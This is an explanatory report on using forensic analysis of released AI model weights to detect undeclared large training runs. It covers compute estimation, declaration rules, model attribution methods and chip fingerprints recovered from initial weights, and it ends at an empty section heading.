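# Using forensic analysis of released AI models to detect undeclared frontier training

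## What undeclared training is and what a finished model can reveal about it

Model forensics means inferring how a developer made an AI model by examining the finished model, without the developer's help. Governments have two reasons to want this information. Several proposed treaties would require states to report large training runs and the chips used for them, and inspectors would need ways to find unreported runs. Export-control agencies try to keep certain chips out of certain countries, and a model trained there on those chips is a clue that some got through.

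Undeclared training is a training run that a law or agreement required someone to report but that no one reported. Whether a run counts depends on the rules in force, so the same unreported run can be a violation under one regime and allowed under another.

### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (roughly, word fragments), and measures how far its guess at each next token is from the real one. The developer then adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the guess slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the model can write and reason. In shorter rounds of post-training, the developer teaches it to answer questions, write code or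 refuse certain requests. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, and the result is called an open-weight model. Others keep the weights and sell access to the model over the internet.

All of this is arithmetic, and specialised AI chips do it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and training compute is the total number of them. Analysts estimate it with a rule of thumb:

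training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations a chip performs per active weight for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments to the weights takes about four more. The formula counts only "active" weights because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token.

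The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

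The same total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

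The first formula uses facts about the model and the second uses facts about a data centre, so an analyst who has both can check one estimate against the other. Catching undeclared training by its compute depends on that check. The second formula also shows that 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,600 H100s running for three months at half their peak speed.

An analyst can hope to infer this way how much compute went into the final training run, including post-training, that produced the model under examination. Total development compute is larger because it also includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. A failed run leaves nothing in the weights of the released model.

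### What a developer has to declare

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three compute-threshold regimes, of which only the European Union's has legal force. A US executive order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked, and the British code of practice is not statutory.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run starts, so the notice may be due before training ends. The notice must give the compute in FLOP to two significant digits, with a tolerance of 30%, and explain how it was estimated. If a provider doesn't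 notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own authority and, since 2 August 2026, fine the provider.

This duty binds whoever places the model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but it does not require an inventory of chips. An investigator in Brussels would therefore have a declared FLOP figure to test but no declared chip stock. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes exploratory research and, when a model is distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger model), the training of the stronger model. A developer can thus truthfully report a low figure for a model that gets much of its ability from somebody else's compute.

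No international agreement yet obliges states to declare training runs. The proposals would go a good deal further than the EU does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence. Their draft has two kinds of declaration:

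- **Training runs.** A state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the training code, the data and a compute estimate, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days a state must hand over a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts different chips by their speed relative to one H100. The register gives location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and the state renews it at least every 90 days.

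Compute thresholds vary widely between proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only four specify a number. The lowest is 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Two other proposals would require a license for training from 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27. Evasion looks much the same under any of these thresholds. In the threat model of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the developer trains on clusters too small for the reporting rule and then does not report the model.

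### Where released models fit into verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into two parts. The first is to check declared uses of large-scale compute, confirming that the developer did what it reported and that what it reported obeys the rules. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, either inside a known data centre or in a secret cluster.

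If all four checks succeed, no large violation took place, where "large" means using thousands of high-end chips over several months. But a rational cheat will pick the route least likely to be discovered, so the weakest check determines how likely the whole system is to catch a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verification will fail first in the search for hidden clusters. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because that much cooling equipment looks odd on a small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. If the owner actively conceals the site, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership records help, but they still expect about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to remain unaccounted for.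 They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Even so, the 2,600 H100s that could reach the EU threshold in three months would fit on a site well below that limit, and 10,000 could reach it in 23 days.

An analyst can study a released model for evidence that training it required more chips, or different ones, than anyone admits to having, without knowing where those chips are. This evidence is relevant to both kinds of undeclared use, hidden clusters and secret work in declared ones, but cannot by itself distinguish them because the extra compute looks the same in either case. An analyst can also use it to detect a false figure in a developer's declaration.

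Baker and colleagues give evidence of this general kind a supplementary role. Their six main layers of verification are security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They put open-source information in a separate list of 15 mechanisms that they consider either too narrow to settle any of the four checks or too easy to circumvent.

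Checking public AI products has three limits. It misses models that run only in private, such as those used for disinformation or internal research. A dishonest developer might recognise a test and give doctored answers. Inspectors may also need to know a model's training history, which its behaviour does not show.

They had in mind checks through a website or a paid connection, and the second and third points change when the weights are published. An analyst who has the weights can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't detect the test, though it could have altered the weights before release. Forensics also tries to recover a model's training history. For example, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described traces of restricted chips in Chinese models in November 2026. The first limit still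 applies, because a state that trains a model and never releases it gives the analyst nothing to examine.

### From a model to an accusation

An investigator who starts from a released model must answer six questions to make a complete case that undeclared training took place. A wrong answer to an early question makes the later answers unreliable.

1. **Whose model is it?** Most developers sign their releases. A leaked, captured or anonymous model needs attribution first.
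2. **Which chips did the developer use?** Chip type matters in its own right to an export-control agency, and it affects how much compute a given stock could have supplied.
3. **How much compute did the final run take?** Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. The number of training tokens leaves no such plain record, so analysts must estimate it or take the developer's word.
4. **Is that more than the developer or state declared?** The comparison may be with a declared FLOP figure or with what the declared chip stock could have produced.
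5. **Is there an innocent explanation?** The developer may have rented chips abroad, or built on somebody else's published model.
6. **Is the evidence strong enough to act on?** The answer depends on the action, since a request for clarification needs far less support than a sanction.

A hypothetical case shows how the later questions interact. A state has declared 5,000 H100-equivalents, and a company there releases a model with 200 billion active parameters that analysts believe was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In three months at half their peak speed, the declared chips could have delivered 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, little more than half of what the model needed. Whether this suggests a violation depends on how long the run lasted, because over six months the same chips would have been enough.

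High capability is weaker evidence of undeclared frontier training than high training compute, because a developer can reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute each time the model answers, which requires no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24.

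Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If each of the first five answers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five were correct would be only 59%. But not every case needs all five. An export-control agency that can show which chips a company used may not need to know how many FLOP they performed. A treaty inspectorate with a solid compute estimate can often proceed without knowing the chip.

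### False alarms and misses

An inspectorate can raise a false alarm by finding undeclared training where none took place, or it can miss undeclared training that did. For any given method, demanding stronger evidence leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how to report detection and false-alarm rates together, though for a different method, which looks for the regular patterns that training produces in a facility's electricity use. In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide training, the method caught at least 96% of runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, it missed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day it still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, at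 a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, an agency checking 500 honestly declared models would wrongly suspect about five of them.

Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, missing an undeclared training run could be the worst possible error. They hold that a single superintelligence, built by anyone outside the agreement, would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and their text presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build one. A reader who accepts those stakes will tolerate many false alarms to avoid one miss. But the same presumption makes a false alarm serious too, because an accounting error or an unusually efficient developer would be suspected of being an existential threat, and the treaty contemplates disabling a persistent violator's chips.

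Much therefore depends on what the inspectorate does first. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose steps of rising severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection, a precautionary shutdown of data centres, and partial penalties. A false alarm that ends with a request for clarification results in a few letters and some lost goodwill. One that leads to more intrusive inspection may expose trade secrets, and a shutdown could have a high economic cost.

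The stakes in an export-control case are smaller and fall on particular companies. The most likely false alarm is a mistake about how a developer got its chips. The US government says that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI both bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). An agency that inferred smuggling from the chip type alone could accuse a company of buying chips it had only rented, and could pursue suppliers who had shipped nothing. If the agency misses a real case, restricted chips keep arriving through the smuggling route. But the next shipment or the next model gives it another chance to detect the smuggling, so it can usually wait for a second piece of evidence before it accuses anyone.

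## Establishing who made a leaked, captured or anonymous model

Investigators start by identifying who made the model. This takes work only when no developer has claimed it, as with a leaked file, a seized disk, or a model posted online under an invented name.

### Securing the file

The investigator first has to make sure that everyone examines the same file. Investigators usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The investigator hashes every file on receipt, deposits the list of hashes with a second party, locks the original against changes and works on copies. A custody record shows where the file came from, who handed it over and who has had access since.

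The record of a downloaded model should include the web address, account name and revision history, because the publisher can replace or delete files at any time. Investigators should copy everything on a seized disk, since they may learn more about the maker from training logs stored with the weights than from the weights themselves. Some older file formats can run hidden code when opened, so investigators should first examine the files on an isolated machine.

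A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. If a file's hash matches that of a known model, the file is that model. A mismatch means little, because compressing the weights or converting them to another format changes the hash but leaves essentially the same model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Any approved researcher could compare the leaked files with Meta's. But a hash cannot show which recipient leaked the model if they all have identical copies.

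### Labels, architecture and tokenizer

Labels are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the site's field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. More than 60% of models there document no parentage. Copyright lines and file names are useful leads, but anyone can edit them. A model's answer when asked who made it is also weak evidence, because a model trained on another company's chat logs may give that company's name.

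Investigators can compare a model's configuration file and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with those of known models. The configuration file lists the number of layers, their width and other dimensions, which must be correct for the model to run. A match in either narrows the field only partly, because developers copy each other's published designs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models with exactly the same architecture as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, from six families that each started from their own random weights.

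A mismatch does not clear anyone either, because a developer can remove layers from somebody else's model, replace its tokenizer, or "upcycle" it into a mixture-of-experts model, in which copies of some layers become parallel "experts" and only a few of them process each token.

### Comparing the weights

Two developers who train the same architecture on the same text end up with different weights because they start from different random numbers. Zhu and colleagues based a statistical test on this. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. A fine-tuned copy keeps the order of the original model, while the orders of independently trained models should agree only by chance. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and measures how well the two orders agree.

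The test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that the models would agree at least as closely as they do if they had started from separate random weights. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models in those related pairs had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu", and users noticed that it answered much like a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. When Zhu and colleagues used the same test to compare miqu with Llama 2-70B, the p-value was about 10^-308, the smallest number their software could store. Two other models with the same architecture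 gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The result supported Mensch's account of the model's ancestry, but the test alone would have pointed to Meta, and only Mistral's admission established who had done the later training.

A copier can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units afterwards. Zhu and colleagues have a second, more robust test for that case, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tackled the problem by asking what a copier can do to the weights without spoiling the model. For the architecture that most language models use, they show that the options are fairly limited. The copier can reorder the model's internal dimensions, flip their signs, rescale them, and rotate the query and key matrices, with which the model decides which earlier tokens matter. AWM undoes these disguises in two steps:

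1. It takes the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain and compares the columns of numbers that represent them. An algorithm then solves an assignment problem: it finds the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total similarity. This recovers the reordering and the sign flips.
2. It applies those corrections to the query and key matrices and compares them layer by layer, using a similarity measure that rotation and rescaling do not affect. The average over all layers is the score.

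Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones. The related pairs covered six kinds of modification, including upcycling, pruning and up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100, while ordinary fine-tunes of Llama 2 mostly scored above 99. The AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, was 1.0. A comparison takes under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An older method, which compares the models' internal activity, gave some unrelated pairs scores above 95.

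AWM compares a model with a candidate parent, so an investigator also needs a library of known models. Bin Adil and Aamir built one with 37 base models. Their tool reads a sample of 100–300 megabytes instead of downloading a whole model, and it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its test. It can work with compressed files and estimate the proportion of each model in a blend.

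If a model matches nothing in a good library of known models, somebody may have trained it from scratch. An inspectorate would most want to identify the maker in this case, but comparing weights is least useful for doing so.

### Signatures of the random seed

A model's random starting weights are generated from a number called the seed, and they leave a trace in the trained model. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model. About 20% of its vocabulary accounted for its predictions on 80% of the inputs, even though an untrained model should have no preferences among tokens. Which tokens it favoured depended on the seed. Training nearly erases these preferences. The correlation between a model's preferences before and after training was only about 0.006, though still above chance.

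SeedPrints compares two models by giving them the same random inputs and finding the output positions with the lowest average values in both. It then tests whether the two models' values at those positions rise and fall together across inputs more than random noise would. If the p-value is below 0.01, it concludes that the models share an origin.

In experiments with small models, each trained model matched its own starting weights. Models from different seeds did not match, even after training on the same data in the same order. The signal weakens with further training. Comparing Llama 2 with a descendant trained on 370 million more tokens gave a p-value of about 10^-96, while comparing it with one trained on 500 billion more gave 0.002. The second result still passes a threshold of 0.01, but so would about one in a hundred unrelated pairs. The 2026 conference version of *SeedPrints* extends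 the tests to large-scale pretraining and reports that the signal remains detectable.

A seed match can link two models that one developer trained separately from the same starting point, as Unemployment Labs found for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro. A match is weaker evidence when the seed is common, such as 42, which many programmers use out of habit. Two teams with the same code, architecture, seed and type of chip could start from identical weights.

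### Why a perfect score is not an error rate

AWM's perfect score does not show that it never matches a model to the wrong developer. The 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models, so the same models appear repeatedly. Even if no two pairs had shared a model, finding no false matches in 90 pairs would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The risk of a false match also grows with the number of models searched. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, checking one model against 37 unrelated ones would produce at least one false match 31% of the time.

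The test models also differ from the ones an inspectorate would care about. None of the base models in AWM's test had more than about 70 billion parameters, and most of the developers weren't hiding anything. AWM's mathematics assumes that a copier wants to keep the model's behaviour intact, so someone willing to sacrifice some quality, or to pay for retraining, can alter the model more to hide its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) still lists sensitivity to such changes as a weakness of weight-based fingerprints.

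A blind trial would give a more useful error rate. Analysts would receive models they had not seen before, some disguised and some with no relative in the library, and a referee would count the mistakes. The weight a match deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the match is if the suspicion is true with how probable it is if the suspicion is false.

### When only the outputs are available

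Developers sometimps put an unreleased model on a public service under a code name to collect feedback. Investigators who come across such a "stealth" model have no weights to examine. Quasar Alpha appeared in April 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In March 2026 many users thought another stealth model, Hunter Alpha, was a new DeepSeek model until Xiaomi claimed it. The developers settled both cases by announcing that the models were theirs, which a developer hiding an undeclared run would not do. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask the host who supplied the model, but investigators without those powers have to rely on the model's behaviour.

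*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) collected many one-token answers from each of 165 models on OpenRouter and compared how often different answers came up. The method assigned 59.5% of models to the right family, against 18.4% by chance. It did better at checking a claimed identity, with false acceptances and false rejections each occurring 7.3% of the time at the setting where the two rates are equal. These error rates are low enough for picking out models to examine more closely, but far too high to support an accusation.

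*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) got much better results under easier conditions. It matched all 76 derived models in its test to the right base family, but there were only six families to choose from, and the right one was always among them. An investigator also needs the model's weights to use the method, because it measures the model's internal activity when handling harmful requests.

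A deeper problem is that outputs reflect training data as well as ancestry. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that models trained independently on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. Correcting for shared vocabulary nearly closed the gap, but the outputs still barely distinguished common data from common weights. Distillation raises the same difficulty, and detecting it requires separate tests.

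### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices. This gave four curves across the model's layers, which the paper correlated with the curves of other models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927. Most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

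A second piece of evidence was the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued another company's training. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source projects. That is a reasonable explanation for the copyright line, since reusing open-source code is normal and licences often require the notice to stay in place, but it does not explain the correlation.

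The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. When Zeng and colleagues tested HonestAGI's method on their own 150 pairs of models, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected only 75% of the related pairs. Tong and colleagues produced a false match. They trained two small models from different seeds on the same web text, then trained one of them further on children's stories. The two models' curves correlated at 0.950, higher than the 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen, although neither model descended from the other. Their models had only 12 layers, so a high correlation could arise by chance more easily than in deeper models. Still, a correlation of 0.927 justifies an investigation, but it doesn't prove descent.

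No such investigation followed. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the calculations. Huawei could have largely settled the matter by showing an outside examiner its training logs and early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), beginning with the random initial weights.

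An inspectorate would attribute all of the compute behind Pangu to Huawei if Huawei trained the model from scratch, but part of it to Alibaba if Huawei started from Qwen.

### Watermarks in leaked weights

A developer can prepare for a leak by adding a faint pattern, or watermark, to its model's weights, with a different one for each customer or data centre. The pattern is too small to affect the model's answers. If a copy turns up online, the developer uses a secret key to check which pattern it carries. Mensch described the leaked miqu file as watermarked. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied three defences against weight theft and found watermarking the most promising, because it is cheap and reasonably robust. Zeng and colleagues are more sceptical of watermarks in general and warn that they may not survive heavy further training.

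A watermark identifies which copy of a model leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it, since a hacker may have stolen the copy from an innocent customer. It is most useful when the developer wants the model's origin known. A developer that trained a model in secret has no reason to produce the key. A treaty could require developers to deposit their keys with the inspectorate, but a developer violating the treaty would leave its undeclared model unmarked.

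### Ancestry and authorship

Even a correct match to a published model is weak evidence of who did the later training, because anyone can download Qwen or Llama and build on it. Someone who wanted to frame Alibaba could fine-tune Qwen, add a few Alibaba copyright lines and post the result anonymously. Lineage tests would correctly show that the model descends from Qwen, but they wouldn't identify who fine-tuned it.

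A match is much stronger evidence when it involves something only the suspect had, such as an unreleased checkpoint or private training data. In 2024, the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One clue was that it could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill the MiniCPM team had taught its model with unpublished data.

The publisher may not be the trainer either. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined 46 models released under Nvidia's Nemotron brand. According to the documentation, 27 started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama and only ten from Nvidia's own. An inspectorate that relied on the brand name would attribute to Nvidia a good deal of compute that Alibaba and Meta had used. Nvidia disclosed all this, but a front company could just as easily publish a model that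 somebody else had trained without disclosing it.

Chang and colleagues require official documentation, verification of checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis, not just statistical similarity, before they accept that one model derives from another. An inspectorate would do well to also record separately who trained the base model, who trained it further and who published it. It can often identify who trained the base model from the weights, but it will usually need evidence from outside the model, such as cloud accounts, payment records or staff testimony, to identify the other two.

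## Identifying the chips a model was created on

A finished model can also carry a hardware fingerprint, a pattern in its weights left by the type of chip that generated its starting weights. The pattern depends on how the chip divided up the work of producing random numbers. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published an investigation based on these fingerprints on 12 November 2026. DePue found the fingerprint of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation.

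US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips, but they published no technical evidence. DePue needed only weights that anyone can download.

### Why starting values depend on the chip

Developers want to be able to repeat an experiment exactly, so their software produces the random starting weights with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator's output looks random but is always the same for the same seed and settings. PyTorch, the software behind most major AI models, uses a generator called Philox.

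An AI chip fills a large array of weights by splitting the job among many threads that run in parallel. The seed determines a separate list of numbers for each thread. The first thread fills the first place in the array, the second thread fills the second place, and so on. When every thread has filled one place, the first thread fills the next empty place with the next number on its list.

Suppose one chip has three threads, A, B and C, and another has four, A to D. Both use the same seed to fill 12 places. A1 is the first number on A's list, A2 the second, and so on.

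| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

The two rows match only in the first three places. Someone who knew the seed could work out from either row how many threads had filled it.

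On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. An array large enough to occupy the whole chip gets 2,048 threads per core. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, lists the resulting totals:

| Chip | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
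| Blackwell GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If real chips followed the toy example exactly, an H100 and a B200 with the same seed would generate the same first 270,336 values of an array and different values after that. In an array of 100 million weights, about 0.3% of the values would match.

Chips with the same number of cores produce the same layout, so the method identifies a group of chips rather than a single product. For example, a Hopper match cannot distinguish an H800 from an H200, although the United States allows exports of the H200 to China under certain conditions.

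### Matching the traces

Training changes most of a model's starting values, but some remain almost unchanged. A language model has a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve a few tokens that never appear in the training text, so training barely changes the rows for those tokens. Most other weights change a good deal but keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values.

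DePue did not know the seed or the number of threads behind any of the models, so he had to search for both together:

1. Choose a seed and a thread count, and calculate the starting values that they would produce.
2. Compare those values with the published weights and score the resemblance.
3. Repeat this for other combinations, and keep the one with the best score.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights left out of the search.

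The seed and the thread count both have to be right. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* explains that the correct seed with the wrong thread count puts the right numbers in the wrong positions.

The fourth step guards against mistaking a lucky match for the true one. Anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find one that resembles the weights fairly well by chance, but only the true combination should keep matching on new weights.

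Models have so many weights that even a faint relationship between two sets of them is detectable. If two sets of *n* numbers are unrelated, the correlation between them typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n*. A correlation of 0.01 would therefore be well within chance variation for 100 weights, but 50 times the typical chance variation for 25 million.

If training has erased the traces, or the search didn't include the true combination, the analyst should find no convincing match and so learn nothing about the chip.

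### The six models

The table gives the last Hopper match and the later Blackwell matches that Unemployment Labs reported for each company.

| Developer | Last Hopper match before the change | Blackwell matches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, 148 cores); V4-Pro (April 2026, 152 cores) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, 152 cores); Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026, 152 cores) |
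| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, 148 cores) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, 152 cores) |

The six models may represent only five separate starts, because Kimi K3.1-Pro shares K3's seed and may simply be K3 with more post-training.

Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, contains traces of both generations. Moonshot released it six weeks before K3 and built it on older weights that match Hopper, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. Most likely, Moonshot added a new component to an old model and generated that component's starting values on a newer chip. Analysts should therefore test each part of a model separately where possible, because a single label for the whole model could hide a later change of hardware.

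The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper rather than Blackwell. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on another kind of AI chip. These results make it less likely that some feature common to all recent Chinese models produces a false Blackwell match.

### Testing the result

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the strongest matches found for the six models. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. It measured each match in sigma, a unit of ordinary random variation, and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. That figure is reasonable, since a standard approximation for the highest of *N* chance scores, √(2 ln *N*), gives 7.7 for 6 trillion. The strongest match for each model was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual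 test in the report reached 20 sigma.

But a high sigma rules out only chance. A different chip that produced exactly the same layout would get the same score. The remaining tests address errors of that kind.

The developers of 24 models had publicly stated which hardware they used, and the fingerprint matched it every time. One of these models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights match a chip with 152 cores.

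This is a good record, but even with no mistakes in 24 independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The result is also stronger evidence about Blackwell chips if many of the 24 models were trained on them than if nearly all were trained on Hopper chips. A larger test set would be hard to assemble from public records. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that few developers disclose training hardware in the documentation of the site's 4,000 most-downloaded models as of May 2026. An inspectorate could instead ask cooperative developers to train small models on chips of known types for a blind trial.

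According to *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), DePue also generated starting values on physical chips for two of the six models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared 469 rows with the published weights. The correlation was above 0.99 in 461 rows, and 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce the matching rows. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived training, and a GB200 reproduced all of them.

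This confirms that real chips produce the calculated layouts. Searching trillions of combinations is laborious, but once someone publishes the matching seed, another laboratory needs only the right chip to check whether it gets the same rows.

### The AMD alternative

Unemployment Labs identified one other way to get the same layouts. The MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, has more processing units than either Blackwell type, but an operator can configure it to use only 148 or 152 of them. DePue tried this and found that the MI300X then arranges the starting values exactly as a Blackwell chip does. The GB200 test on Kimi K3 therefore shows that a GB200 could have produced the surviving rows, but it doesn't rule out other chips.

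DePue distinguished Nvidia's chips from AMD's using a small difference in how they carry out one calculation. The results are the same for most starting values, but Owen reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 377 surviving values for which they differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of these values and neither result for the other 14. None matched AMD's, so the test is decisive for this model.

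It did not settle the question for the other five, probably because such a fine comparison needs starting values that training has left almost unchanged. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them too, since a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. The numbers also make AMD less likely, because developers using its chips would have had to settle on exactly 148 or 152 units, the core counts of Nvidia's two types of Blackwell.

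The distinction matters less to an export-control agency, because the MI300X also requires a licence for export to China. It matters more to an inspectorate that wants to compare the model with a register of declared chips. DePue thought of only one alternative, AMD, so other analysts should look for further combinations of hardware and software that give the same layouts.

### From starting weights to training

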